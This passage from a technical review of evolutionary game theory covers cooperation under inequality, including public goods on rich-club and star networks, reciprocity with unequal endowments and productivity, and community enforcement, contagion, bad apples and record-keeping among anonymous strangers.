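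| Good | What a producer with k neighbours pays | What each neighbour receives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| pp | ck | b | Helping each colleague separately |
| ff | c | b/k | Dividing a fixed donation of blood |
| pf | c | b | Looking after a park, or releasing free software |

The two schemes in Pacheco and colleagues' game correspond to pp-goods and ff-goods. (The remaining combination, a fixed benefit with a proportional cost, is less common.) If everyone has the same number of neighbours, the three goods differ only in the scale of b and c, but they can have very different effects on unequal networks.

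McAvoy and colleagues add up payoffs and assume weak selection. Their threshold is the ratio b/c above which a single producer is more likely to take over than a single non-producer. Under pairwise comparison, only unequal networks can favour producers. For pp-goods, a positive threshold is at least 1, so such a good can spread only if its benefit exceeds its cost. The other two goods can spread even when their cost exceeds their benefit.

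### The rich club

McAvoy and colleagues' clearest example is a network of m central players, each linked to everyone, and n peripheral players, each linked only to the central ones. The next table gives the thresholds under pairwise comparison, calculated from their general formula, first as the periphery becomes very large and then for 1,000 players.

| Good | Threshold for very large n | Threshold for 6 central and 994 peripheral players |
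|---|---|---|
| pp | 4m − 1 | 24.2 |
| ff | 0 | 0.28 |
| pf | 0 | 0.05 |

In a large rich club, the coalescence time of a central and a peripheral player is 4m − 1. This time determines how much the cost of producing disadvantages producers. A central player's benefit from the producers around her grows with n. If her own cost is fixed, as for ff-goods and pf-goods, the benefit eventually outweighs it however small b is. For pp-goods, her cost also grows with n, so the threshold approaches 4m − 1 instead of zero.

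On a star, a rich club with one central player, a good can spread even if it costs more than it yields. Take 500 players and an ff-good with b = 0.1 and c = 1. The first producer is probably a leaf and is slightly worse off than everyone else. The hub may by chance copy her, and a few other leaves may then copy the hub. Once 11 leaves are producers, a producing hub earns 11 × 0.1 − 1 = 0.1, more than anyone else, so selection favours further spread.

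The reverse process is much harder to start. When everyone produces, the hub earns 48.9 and each leaf about −1. A leaf that stops producing avoids a loss of 1, but the hub still earns far more and has little reason to copy it. At the most favourable strength of selection, the population spends about 64 per cent of its time in the state where everyone produces, even though all 499 leaves are worse off there.

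The outcome still depends on the update rule. Under the death-birth rule, a star never favours producers of any of these goods. In a rich club with several central players and a very large periphery, only ff-goods have a positive threshold. With m central players, this threshold approaches 4m(2m − 1)/(m − 1), which is 52.8 when m = 6, so a good whose cost exceeds its benefit cannot spread in such a population.

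### When cooperation spreads but welfare falls

In this report's opening examples, a population of cooperators was always better off than a population of defectors. This is no longer guaranteed when costs and benefits fall on different people. The payoffs below are for the rich club with 6 central and 994 peripheral players when everyone produces and c = 1. If nobody produced, everyone would get 0. Each benefit is above the threshold under pairwise comparison, so selection favours all four goods.

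| Good | Benefit b | Total payoff | Each central player | Each peripheral player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ff | 0.5 | −500 | 82 | −1.00 |
| ff | 2 | 1,000 | 330 | −0.99 |
| pf | 0.1 | 196 | 99 | −0.40 |
| pp | 25 | 287,000 | 24,000 | 144 |

The first good makes the population as a whole poorer. The second and third make it richer in total, but 994 of the 1,000 players lose. Only the fourth benefits everyone, and it has by far the highest threshold.

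Less extreme networks can have similar effects. McAvoy and colleagues calculated thresholds for a network of 379 scientists linked by joint publications, using the imitation rule. The thresholds were 7.21 for pp-goods, 2.57 for ff-goods and 0.85 for pf-goods. An ff-good that barely passes its threshold raises total wealth but leaves 75 of the scientists, nearly 20 per cent, worse off than if nobody produced it. The ratio b/c has to reach 34 for nobody to lose. A scientist needs a ratio that high to break even if her only co-author divides a fixed benefit among 34 people.

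One remedy is for central players to contribute more, enough that each neighbour gets back what she put in. This in effect turns an ff-good into a pp-good. In a large rich club with six central players, it raises the threshold from nearly zero to 23, so selection may no longer favour producers.

A common pool can work better. Producers put a share θ of the benefit into the pool, which everyone then divides equally. This multiplies the threshold by 1/(1 − θ). On a star of 100 players under pairwise comparison, the threshold for an ff-good is only about 0.06 without a pool. With b = 2 and c = 1, the leaves gain on balance once θ reaches about one half, which raises the threshold to about 0.12. The good can therefore still spread easily, and everyone gains from it.

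Repeated interaction does not solve the problem in the same way. Playing TFT with each neighbour lowers the threshold, but when everyone plays it, everyone produces in every round, and the same people lose as before. On the scientists' network, a high enough chance of another round allows ff-goods to spread even if b is less than c. Reciprocity is certain to be harmless only if, in every pair, each partner receives at least as much as she gives up. This is true for pp-goods on any network as long as b exceeds c. For ff-goods, a peripheral player in a rich club may give up far more for a central player than she gets in return.

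## Populations in which players differ in resources, game or learning

Reciprocity sustains cooperation because a player who defects loses her partner's future help. A partner with few resources has little help to withdraw, so unequal resources can weaken this threat. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) calculated how unequal resources can be before reciprocity no longer sustains cooperation. They found that this limit depends on which players are good at producing what the group shares.

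### Unequal resources and productivity

In each round of the game, player i receives an endowment e_i and decides how much of it to put into a common fund. Her contribution is multiplied by her productivity r_i, and all n players share the total equally. Productivities lie between 1 and n, so a contribution raises the group's total payoff but lowers the contributor's own.

With two players, player i gets back r_i/2 of each token they contribute and loses the rest. A player using the strategy Grim contributes everything until somebody fails to, and nothing from then on. Hauser and colleagues prove that if any strategies can sustain full cooperation, it can also be sustained by both players using Grim.

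If player 1 stops contributing, she saves (1 − r₁/2)e₁ per round for 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, where w is again the chance of another round. From the second round on, she loses her half of player 2's contribution, r₂e₂/2, for w/(1 − w) rounds on average. She does at least as well by contributing if

w r₂e₂ ≥ (2 − r₁)e₁.

Player 2 contributes if w r₁e₁ ≥ (2 − r₂)e₂. Full cooperation requires both conditions.

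A player with a larger endowment gains more by defecting, and the punishment she faces for it grows with her partner's endowment. If both productivities are 1.6, cooperation can last only if the richer player has at most 4w times as much as the poorer one, where w is the probability of another round. Cooperation therefore fails at any ratio above four to one, whatever the value of w. Hauser and colleagues prove that full cooperation is also impossible in larger groups once one player's share of the endowment is large enough.

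When productivities are equal, an equal division of endowments is the most favourable to cooperation. If instead r₁ = 1.9 and r₂ = 1.3, player 1 loses only 0.05 on each token she contributes, while player 2 loses 0.35. With equal endowments, player 2 is therefore more likely to defect, and cooperation needs w to be at least 0.37. Moving some of player 2's endowment to player 1 reduces what player 2 can withhold and increases what she would lose if player 1 stopped contributing.

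Multiplying the two conditions removes the endowments:

w² ≥ (2 − r₁)(2 − r₂)/(r₁r₂).

In this example, w must be at least 0.17. Cooperation is possible at that value only if player 1 receives 2.19 times as much as player 2, or 69 per cent of the total.

In a group of three, the best division of endowments can leave one player with nothing. Suppose productivities are 2.9, 1.5 and 1.1 and w = 0.5. With equal endowments, full cooperation is possible and gives each player a payoff of 0.61 of the group's total endowment. Giving 80 per cent of the total to the most productive player and 20 per cent to the second raises each player's payoff to 0.87. The third player has no endowment but still receives a third of the fund.

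Players may not all agree to a redistribution of endowments that makes full cooperation possible. In another of Hauser and colleagues' examples, players are equally productive but benefit unequally from the fund. One player gets a third of the total if endowments are equal and nobody cooperates, but only 0.15 after the redistribution.

### Testing the prediction with people

Grim is a poor guide to behaviour when people make mistakes, because one mistake ends cooperation for good. Hauser and colleagues therefore also simulated players who revise their strategies. Copying the most successful player makes little sense here, since a strategy that suits a rich player may not suit a poor one. Instead, each player compares her payoff with what a randomly chosen alternative strategy would have earned her. High levels of cooperation evolved only where win-stay, lose-shift was an equilibrium. Under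 that strategy a defection costs only one round of mutual cooperation, so the condition is stricter:

w[(r₁e₁ + r₂e₂)/2 − e_i] ≥ (1 − r_i/2)e_i for both players.

In the experiment, 436 people recruited online were paired at random, and 203 pairs finished. Each pair played at least 20 rounds. The two players' endowments totaled 100 tokens per round, and each player knew the other's endowment and productivity. The table gives player 1's values first. The surplus is the percentage by which total payoffs exceeded total endowments.

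| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Lowest w for Grim | Lowest w for win-stay, lose-shift | Share contributed | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| Unequal endowments | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75 | None | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| Unequal productivities | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| Aligned inequality | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 73.5% | 55.1% |
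| Misaligned inequality | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | None | None | 45.5% | 23.1% |

Contributions were high in the three treatments where win-stay, lose-shift can be an equilibrium and much lower in the other two. People contributed less than half in the treatment where only endowments were unequal, even though Grim's condition would have allowed full cooperation.

Aligned inequality raised the surplus because more of the contributed tokens came from the more productive player, although contributions were no higher than with equal endowments. Most of the gain went to that player, who earned 84.2 tokens per round. Her partner earned 70.8, about what each player earned when only productivities differed.

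Under misaligned inequality, the richer player would earn 72.5 tokens if both players contributed everything, less than the 75 he could keep. On average, he contributed 40 per cent of his endowment and his poorer partner contributed 63 per cent of hers. In one round in eight, both gave exactly 25 tokens, all of her endowment and a third of his.

### How much inequality is best

Hilbe and Chatterjee, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, returned to this question with Hübner, Staab and others in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas* (2024), which distinguishes the most resilient division of endowments from the most efficient one. The resilient division allows full cooperation at the lowest possible w. The efficient division gives the highest total payoff among all divisions that allow full cooperation at the actual w. Both favour productive players, but the efficient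 division is more unequal unless productivities are equal or only one division can sustain cooperation.

With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, the resilient division gives the more productive player 69 per cent of the total endowment. The efficient division gives her 93 per cent as w approaches 1. She then gains no more from full cooperation than from keeping her endowment, so a small disturbance can end cooperation. In simulations of players who learn and make errors, total payoffs were highest between these two divisions. With an error rate of 4.3 per cent, they peaked when she received 79 per cent. Noisier conditions generally moved the best division towards the resilient one.

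Larger groups need a more equal division of resources to keep cooperation resilient. Hübner and colleagues consider three players with productivities of about 3.0, 2.7 and 2.5. The most resilient division gives nearly everything to the first player and sustains cooperation even at w = 0.005. If the group has two players of each kind, the most resilient division is almost equal, and cooperation requires w to be at least 0.238. In a large group, each player gets back only a small part of what she contributes, so differences in productivity hardly affect the temptation to defect.

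All these results assume that each contribution adds to the fund regardless of what others give. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang tested this assumption in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (2026), using 16 treatments and more than 1,600 participants at a university in Beijing. In the games where it held, aligned inequality again produced the largest surplus, in groups of two and of four. In the other games, the fund paid everyone a fixed reward if total contributions reached a threshold, and nothing otherwise. Unequal endowments lowered the surplus in these threshold games, whether or not the richer players were more productive.

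Players in a threshold game have to agree on how much each should give, which is harder when their endowments are unequal. A rich player may think it fair for everyone to give the same amount, while a poor player may prefer that everyone give the same proportion. Pairs with unequal endowments missed the threshold especially often in the first few rounds. In groups of four, success rates stayed low throughout.

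Older experiments are less favourable to inequality. According to the review in *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations*, unequal endowments tend to reduce cooperation even when people play only once, and the rich often contribute a smaller share than the poor. Most of those experiments varied only one kind of inequality. The case for unequal endowments therefore holds only when endowments match productivity and contributions are simply added together.

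### Mixed strategies in the population

Players with equal resources can still differ in how they respond to one another. Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied populations of players with different strategies in *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992). They concluded that tit for tat gets cooperation started among defectors, but that more generous strategies then replace it.

An example shows why both steps happen. Players play an infinitely repeated donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and each makes the wrong move 1 per cent of the time. A generous player copies her partner's last move, as TFT does, but forgives one defection in three. The table gives the row player's average payoff per round.

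| | Against AllD | Against TFT | Against generous players |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllD | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.02 |
| TFT | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.92 |
| Generous | −0.31 | 1.88 | 1.94 |

Defectors exploit generous players, who do better than unconditional defectors (AllD) only once they make up just over a quarter of the population. Tit-for-tat (TFT) needs only 1 per cent, because defectors gain almost nothing from it. Once TFT is common, long runs of retaliation lower its payoff, and two TFT players cooperate only half the time. Generous players return to cooperation quickly, so they do better than TFT does against both TFT players and generous players.

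Someone who always defects against a player who forgives with probability q gets help worth about bq per round, while two players who cooperate each get b − c per round. The generous strategy therefore resists defectors only if q is below 1 − c/b, which is two thirds here.

Similarly, in Hauser and colleagues' simulations, strategies like TFT usually displaced the defectors, and win-stay, lose-shift then replaced the TFT-like strategies because it copes better with errors. A mixed population therefore helps cooperation if it contains some strict reciprocators, even if they do not last. These players can aim their retaliation at the defector, which is harder among strangers who keep changing partners.

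### Games that change with behaviour

In the models so far, a player who defects loses only her partner's future help. Defection may also damage a resource the players share, as when overfishing leaves a smaller catch for everyone. Christian Hilbe, Štěpán Šimsa, Chatterjee and Nowak modelled this in *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (2018), where the players' choices in one round can change the game they play in the next.

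Suppose the benefit of cooperation is 1.8 in a good game and 1.2 in a poor one, and the cost is 1 in both. Mutual cooperation leads to the good game in the next round, and anything else leads to the poor game. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates every second round with a player who always defects, so the defector gets half the benefit on average.

| | Always defecting | Cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Good game only | 0.9 | 0.8 |
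| Poor game only | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Behaviour determines the game | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Defection yields a higher payoff than cooperation in either game alone. But when players' behaviour determines which game they play, cooperation yields more, because defectors remain in the poorer game while cooperators stay in the better one. The difference between the games thus adds to the punishment for defecting. This works only if players expect to meet again and the game deteriorates soon after a defection.

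### Mixing different games on a network

Games can also change for reasons unrelated to behaviour. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, studied this on networks under the death-birth rule, with weak selection and averaged payoffs. Random switching between richer and poorer versions of the same game gives cooperation no special advantage, and cooperation does best when the richest version is always played. Switching between different kinds of game can matter more. Selection never favours cooperators on a star network or in a well-mixed population if every round is a donation game, but it can if some rounds are snowdrift games.

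In Zhang and colleagues' snowdrift game, one cooperator is enough to give both players b, and two cooperators share the cost c. Let q now be the share of rounds in which players face this game. Under weak selection only the average payoffs matter:

R = b − c + qc/2, S = qb − c, T = b and P = 0.

The structure coefficient σ is 1 on a star, so cooperators are more likely to take over than defectors if R + S exceeds T + P. This means

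b/c > 2/q − 1/2.

For a large well-mixed population, the one-third rule gives b/c > 3/(2q) − 1/4 as the condition for a single cooperator to have a better than neutral chance of taking over, where q is the fraction of rounds that are snowdrift games. This threshold is 2.75 if half the rounds are snowdrift games and 14.75 if one in ten is. The earlier threshold is 3.5 in the first case and 19.5 in the second.

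Zhang and colleagues find that on a star, any share of snowdrift games, however small, makes the threshold finite. A well-mixed population of N players has a positive threshold only if the share of donation games is below (2N − 4)/(2N − 1), so with 100 players, more than about 1.5 per cent of rounds must be snowdrift games.

These results are weaker than they may sound, because cooperation succeeds in a dilemma that mixing has changed, not in the original one. Whenever b/c is above either threshold, qb is larger than c, so S is larger than P. The average game is then a snowdrift game, in which a player surrounded by defectors does better by cooperating.

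Zhang and colleagues also examined games that change with the players' behaviour on a network. They report that such changes favour cooperation in donation games, but not in snowdrift or public goods games.

### Fast and slow learners

People also differ in how often they reconsider what they do. In *Doubly heterogeneous networks facilitate the emergence of collective cooperation*, Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2023) gave each player her own update rate. The model otherwise uses the death-birth rule, weak selection and averaged payoffs.

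The simulated networks had 100 players with six neighbours on average. When everyone updated equally often, cooperation needed a higher benefit-to-cost ratio in scale-free networks than in networks where players had more equal numbers of neighbours. When a player with k neighbours updated at a rate of 1/k, scale-free networks needed the lowest ratio, which was below six. Rates proportional to k made cooperation harder than equal rates did.

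The formula for the threshold is still t₂/(t₃ − t₁). Only the coalescence times change, because a strategy traced back in time stays longer with a player who rarely updates. For two stars of 50 players each, with linked hubs, the formula gives the following thresholds.

| How often a hub updates | (b/c)* |
|---|---|
| Once for every 50 updates by a leaf | 1.06 |
| As often as a leaf | 2.54 |
| 50 times as often as a leaf | 27.5 |

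To take over both stars, cooperators usually have to win one hub, convert its leaves, then win the other hub and convert its leaves. A hub that updates often is likely to copy a defecting leaf before its other leaves have become cooperators. A hub that rarely updates keeps cooperating long enough for its leaves to copy it, and their cooperation then makes the other hub easier to convert.

Slow hubs are not always enough for selection to favour cooperation. On a single star, t₃ equals t₁ at any combination of hub and leaf rates, so no benefit is large enough. Cooperation suffers if the slow players are instead those with few neighbours, because the hubs are then fast by comparison.

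### Learners who trust their own results

Players may also use different update rules. In Xiaochen Wang's *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (2026), each player gives some weight θ to her own payoff and the rest to the payoffs of the neighbours she consults. At θ = 0, a player who consults all her neighbours follows the death-birth rule. As θ approaches 1, she almost never changes her strategy.

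If everyone has the same θ, a higher value makes cooperation harder, for the same reason that the imitation rule has a higher threshold than the death-birth rule. If θ varies, it matters which players have the higher values on a scale-free network, but not on a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours. When the average θ on a scale-free network is high, cooperation does better if hubs have the highest values. When the average is low, it does slightly better if players with few neighbours have the higher values.

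Raising θ for the hubs alone first hinders cooperation and then helps it. In Wang's model, the intensity of competition between a hub and a neighbour is (1 − θ_H)(θ_H + θ_L), where θ_H is the hub's weight and θ_L the neighbour's. If θ_L = 0.2, the intensity rises from 0.20 at θ_H = 0 to 0.36 at θ_H = 0.4, then falls to 0.11 at θ_H = 0.9. A moderately self-reliant hub often compares itself with its neighbours, which puts cooperators at a disadvantage, but a very self-reliant hub hardly updates and resembles the slow hubs in Meng and colleagues' model.

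Wang looked for this pattern among 464,853 developers on GitHub, where people share and jointly write software. He counted work on other people's projects as cooperation, and treated the 5 per cent of developers with the most collaborators as hubs. He measured a hub's self-reliance by how consistently the hub behaved across projects and how often the hub rejected changes proposed by outsiders. Cooperation among a hub's collaborators first fell and then rose with the hub's self-reliance, as in the model. Cooperation averaged 0.544 around self-reliant hubs who had recently looked at their collaborators' work, and 0.327 around hubs with neither characteristic.

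Self-reliance still predicted cooperation after Wang controlled for the hubs' activity and number of collaborators. But the data do not show that it caused the cooperation, because well-run projects may attract both selective maintainers and willing contributors. Rejecting a proposed change is also only a rough measure of refusing to copy someone's strategy.

The effect is different if self-reliance depends on strategy instead of position. In Wang's model under weak selection, cooperators are more likely to take over than defectors whenever they give more weight to their own results than defectors do. The benefits and costs of cooperation hardly matter. Cooperators spread because they are slower to give up their strategy, and a behaviour that helped nobody would spread in the same way if its adopters were equally reluctant to change.

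## Cooperation among strangers through community enforcement

In Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, players meet a random partner each period. They cannot tell partners apart and know only what happened in their own meetings, so they cannot rely on tit-for-tat. Cooperation can still hold through contagion, in which each player cooperates until a partner defects and then defects against everyone from then on.

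Each of these players looks ahead, and the rule is an equilibrium if nobody could earn more over her whole future by breaking it while the others follow it. Players do not copy successful neighbours or replace one another, so the strength of selection and the fixation probability play no part. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, points out that this approach considers every possible strategy, while evolutionary models usually compare a few chosen by the modeller. But the approach does not explain how a population comes to follow the rule, and universal defection is always an equilibrium too. Kandori's work on random changes deals with the choice between stable outcomes in games without repetition, but Wolitzky knows of no similar work on repeated games.

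### Four strangers

Suppose four players form two random pairs each period. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0 each. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 1 + g, and the cooperator gets −l. A payoff in the next period counts β times as much as the same payoff now. The discount factor β can also stand for the chance of another round, written w in earlier sections. The calculation applies the general method from *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria* (Camera and Gioffré, 2014).

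One player now starts to defect and never stops, while the others follow the contagion rule.

1. In the first period her partner cooperates, so she earns 1 + g. From then on there are two defectors.
2. In the next period the two defectors meet each other with probability 1/3. Both earn 0 and nothing changes. With probability 2/3 each of them meets a cooperator, earns 1 + g and turns her into a defector.
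3. Once all four defect, nobody earns anything again.

Defection takes 2.5 periods on average to reach everyone. Let v₂ be what a defector can expect from the moment there are two of them. Then

v₂ = (2/3)(1 + g) + (β/3)v₂, so v₂ = 2(1 + g)/(3 − β).

The first cheat expects (1 + g) + βv₂ in total, and a player who always cooperates gets 1/(1 − β). Cheating does not pay if

3 − β ≥ (1 + g)(1 − β)(3 + β).

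At g = 1, cooperation among strangers requires β to be at least 0.69. In a fixed pair whose members never forgive, a cheat earns 1 + g once and nothing afterwards, so β only has to be at least g/(1 + g), or 0.5. Strangers must be more patient because a cheat can exploit other cooperators before defection has spread to them.

The same calculation gives 0.74 for six players and 0.77 for eight. The requirement rises slowly because the number of defectors grows roughly exponentially until most players defect. According to Wolitzky, contagion deters cheating in a population of N if (1 − β) log N is small. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so players in a population of that size need only care about a future that is long compared with 14 periods.

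### Why a victim might not retaliate

The threat deters a cheat only if her victim would carry it out. The victim knows that there are now two defectors, herself and the cheat. If she defects at once instead of cooperating, she gains g if she meets a cooperator, which happens with probability 2/3, and avoids losing l if she meets the cheat.

She could instead cooperate for one more period and start defecting after that. If she meets a cooperator, that partner remains a cooperator, so the next period begins with three defectors instead of four. The victim then has a 1/3 chance of meeting the last cooperator and earning 1 + g. She prefers to defect at once if

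(2g + l)/3 ≥ β(2/3)(1 + g)/3, which simplifies to 2β(1 + g) ≤ 3(2g + l).

At g = 1, players would rather spread a defection than contain it, whatever the value of β. At g = l = 0.1, players with β above 0.41 are patient enough that they would rather contain it, while deterrence requires β to be at least 0.21.

In the donation game, dividing the payoffs by b − c gives g = l = c/(b − c). The second condition then becomes β ≤ 4.5c/b, so the upper limit on β falls as the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c rises.

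| b/c | g and l | Fixed pair: β at least | Four strangers: β at least | Four strangers: β at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | No limit |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.54 | No limit |
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

A high benefit makes cheating easier to deter, but it also gives the victim more reason to protect the cooperation that is left. With b/c = 11 and β = 0.9, the contagion rule is an equilibrium in the weak sense that nobody wants to cheat first if everyone believes the threat, but a victim who thought about it would not follow the rule.

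Kandori assumed that l, the loss from cooperating with a defector, is large. Camera and Gioffré calculate that l = N − 2 is always large enough. In a population of 100, that is a loss of 98, where mutual cooperation is worth 1. In *Lecture 16*, Pei (2023) calls the losses required in large populations implausible.

### Milder punishment

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, removed the need for a large l by making the punishment milder. In his version, everyone sees the same random number each period, and if it is high enough, all players go back to cooperating. Let q be the probability that punishment continues. Then βq replaces β in both conditions for the four strangers. With g = l = 0.1 and β = 0.9, both conditions hold if q is between 0.23 and 0.45. At q = 1/3, the group forgives two out of three defections before any punishment begins,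 and the remaining risk of punishment still deters cheating.

The method works for any g and l if players are patient enough. A player loses less by spreading defection when many others already defect, because one more defector makes little difference. Ellison could therefore set q so that a player is exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting if she has seen no defection, and prefers to defect once she has seen one.

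Players can use the calendar instead of the random number. They treat periods 1, 11, 21 and so on as one game, periods 2, 12, 22 and so on as another, and punish a defection only within the game where it happened. Successive rounds of the same game are then ten periods apart, so a discount factor of 0.9 becomes 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which is again between 0.21 and 0.41. Jindani (2019), in *Community enforcement using modal actions*, quotes Ellison's remark that people might then cheat on every third Friday and cooperate on all other days.

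Ellison also addressed mistakes. Under Kandori's original rule, one accidental defection eventually ends cooperation for good, but with the random number, the population recovers. Patient players then cooperate almost all the time if each errs rarely and independently. Without the random number, cooperation eventually breaks down, but so slowly that payoffs can stay close to those of full cooperation. Wolitzky objects that these results assume a fixed population size as errors become rare, so they do not cover a population that grows fast enough that somebody still errs in most periods.

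Contagion also relies on the fact that, in the prisoner's dilemma, a player who punishes by defecting gains immediately. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, give an example where she does not. Sellers choose high or low effort, and buyers choose an expensive or a cheap product without seeing the effort. The expensive product gives a buyer 2 if effort is high and −1 if it is low. The cheap product gives her 1 or 0. Suppose one of ten sellers cheats in the first period. His victim will probably meet an honest seller next, so she expects 1.7 from the expensive product and 0.9 from the cheap one. Punishing would lower her payoff immediately and also spread low effort among the sellers she will meet later.

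Deb and González-Díaz solve this by delaying the punishment. During a long opening phase, buyers who meet a cheat carry on as before. When the phase ends, each victim believes that the cheating began in the first period and that the cheat has by now met nearly every buyer. She expects the other victims to start punishing at the same time, so holding back would do little to preserve cooperation. The strategy requires players to reason about events they have not seen and to agree on when the opening phase ends.

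### A few players who always defect

Random mistakes are independent from one period to the next, but some people may defect every time. Ellison warned that one such player would ruin a contagion strategy. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved that in a large anonymous population no other strategy does much better, however patient the remaining players are.

In the model, each player has a small probability of being a "bad" type who always defects. The others are rational, and nobody knows exactly how many bad players there are. The proof compares a rational player's equilibrium strategy with imitating a bad player.

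- If a rational player always defects, the population behaves exactly as it would with one more bad player.
- In a large population, 101 bad players are almost as likely as 100, so her defection hardly changes what the others can expect to see. It therefore hardly changes how they treat her.
- Always defecting thus cannot earn much less than the equilibrium strategy, or much more, since otherwise she would switch to it.
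- In every period in which a rational player cooperates, she earns less than a defector by at least a fixed amount. Rational players can therefore cooperate only rarely.

The limit on cooperation depends on Δ, which measures how much one additional bad player changes the distribution of the number of bad players. If the expected number of bad players is n, Δ is about 1/√(2πn). With g = l = 1, rational players in a large population cooperate at most a fraction 4Δ of the time. The table applies this limit to populations in which 1 per cent of players are bad.

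| Players | Expected number of bad players | Δ | Most that rational players can cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 12.6% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4.0% | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.4% | 1.6% |

The result requires uncertainty about the number of bad players as well as their presence. If everyone knew there were exactly 100, a 101st defector would reveal that somebody was cheating, and the bound would no longer apply. The bound is also uninformative in small groups. With g = l = 1 and one bad player expected, 4Δ is above 100 per cent.

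Better information about behaviour does not help while players remain anonymous. The theorem holds even if everyone sees every action, because nobody can single out the person who deserves punishment.

Two people who recognise each other and meet often enough can ignore everyone else and punish each other's defections. But in a population of 1,001, a player meets any particular partner only once in 1,000 periods on average. At β = 0.99, a payoff 1,000 periods away counts for about 0.00004 of the same payoff today. Wolitzky reports that when pairs meet this rarely, bad players again make cooperation nearly impossible, even if everyone can recognise everyone else. Each meeting shows how one person behaved, so keeping track of 1,000 people takes on the order of 1,000 meetings, by which time punishment comes too late to matter. Seeing the latest actions of a few more people each period does not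 change this if their number stays fixed as the population grows.

Gossip can make cooperation possible again. If partners tell each other what they think of everyone else before they play, the information passed in a single meeting grows with the population, and cooperation is possible under the mild condition that (1 − β) log N is small. However, punishing identified individuals is not sufficient in every game. *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) shows that voluntary contributions to a public good still fail in large populations if bad players never contribute, even when the group can reward individual contributors.

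### Labels

In the second main result of Kandori's 1992 paper, each player carries a label that her partner can see, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence. Kandori proved that if players are patient enough, any outcome that is better for everyone than what each could secure alone can arise in equilibrium. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems.

In Jindani's account, the label shows how many more periods others should punish the player. Someone who cheats receives a positive number. Her next partners see it and punish her, and any partner who fails to do so receives a label too. When the number reaches zero, she is in good standing again. A mistake therefore affects only a few people for a limited time, and the population always returns to cooperation.

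It is hard to know which label a player deserves. If she defected last period, she may have cheated an innocent partner or punished a guilty one. To tell which, an observer must know her partner's standing, which depends on how that partner treated earlier partners, whose standing depends in turn on their own histories. Kandori assumed that some institution determines the labels. In his conclusion, he wrote that perhaps the most important question he had left open was how a community would provide this information.

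Jindani's answer is to let each player meet at least three partners per period. An observer can then compare how a player treated someone with how most others treated the same person. A player who defected when the others cooperated was cheating, while one who cooperated when the others defected was failing to punish. In his prisoner's dilemma example, players need to look back only one period. The approach suits a town where people deal with several neighbours at once, but not a market where each sale involves only two people.

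### Which records are enough

Simpler labels can also work, such as one Wolitzky describes that depends only on the actions in a player's own past meetings. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player's label stays good as long as she and her partner have made the same choice in every meeting. After the first mismatch, it becomes bad permanently. Two players with good labels cooperate, and all other pairs defect.

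A player with a good record who cheats another gains g once and earns nothing afterwards. Cooperating is therefore better if β is at least g/(1 + g), the same threshold as for a fixed pair, however large the population is. She also has a reason to punish a partner with a bad record, because cooperating would make her lose l and spoil her own record. The rule penalizes victims, whose records turn bad together with the cheat's, but defection spreads no further because two players who both defect keep the records they had.

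In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021) studied record-keeping systems in an infinite population where players occasionally err and newcomers replace those who leave. When records reflect both players' actions, cooperation survives. As errors become rare and players stay longer, the share of good records can approach 100 per cent.

Records of only a player's own actions are much weaker. Let r be the future gain from having cooperation rather than defection on one's record. A player cooperates with a cooperator only if r is at least g, and defects against a defector only if r is at most l. Her record does not show what her partner did, so r is the same in both cases, and she can do both only if g is at most l.

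In the donation game, where g equals l, own-action records cannot give a player a definite reason both to reward and to punish, because she is indifferent about at least one of the two choices. Clark and colleagues require equilibria in which players are never indifferent and partners never settle for a stable outcome when another would be better for both. Under these requirements, own-action records support no cooperation in the donation game. If l is larger than g, they can support full cooperation in some games but not all. In the harsher games where full cooperation is possible, it requires "supercooperators", players who must cooperate with any partner because of their records.

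Much of this difficulty disappears if either partner can refuse to play. Refusal gives both players less than mutual cooperation but more than mutual defection. Players can then punish a partner with a bad record by refusing to play. A refusal cannot be mistaken for cheating, because nobody would gain by refusing to play with a cooperator. A record of each player's own actions is then enough to sustain cooperation.

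More detailed records can make cooperation harder to sustain. Wolitzky describes a model by Bhaskar and Thomas in which lenders see exactly when a borrower defaulted during the last T periods. If her only default happened T periods ago, it is about to disappear from the record, so a lender has no reason to refuse her. Borrowers foresee this, which in effect shortens the record to T − 1 periods. Repeating the argument shortens it further, until no lending is left. Lending becomes possible if lenders see only whether a default occurred in the last T periods, because they then cannot identify borrowers whose defaults are about to expire.

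In practice, records also depend on honest reports and stable identities. When buyers and sellers on eBay could rate each other, sellers often answered a bad rating with one of their own. In 2008 eBay switched to rating only sellers. A trader with a bad record may also return under a new name. Friedman and Resnick showed that a community can deter this by making newcomers accept worse terms at first. If interactions sometimes go wrong by accident, these worse terms keep payoffs below those of full cooperation, however patient the players are.

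### When good faith often fails
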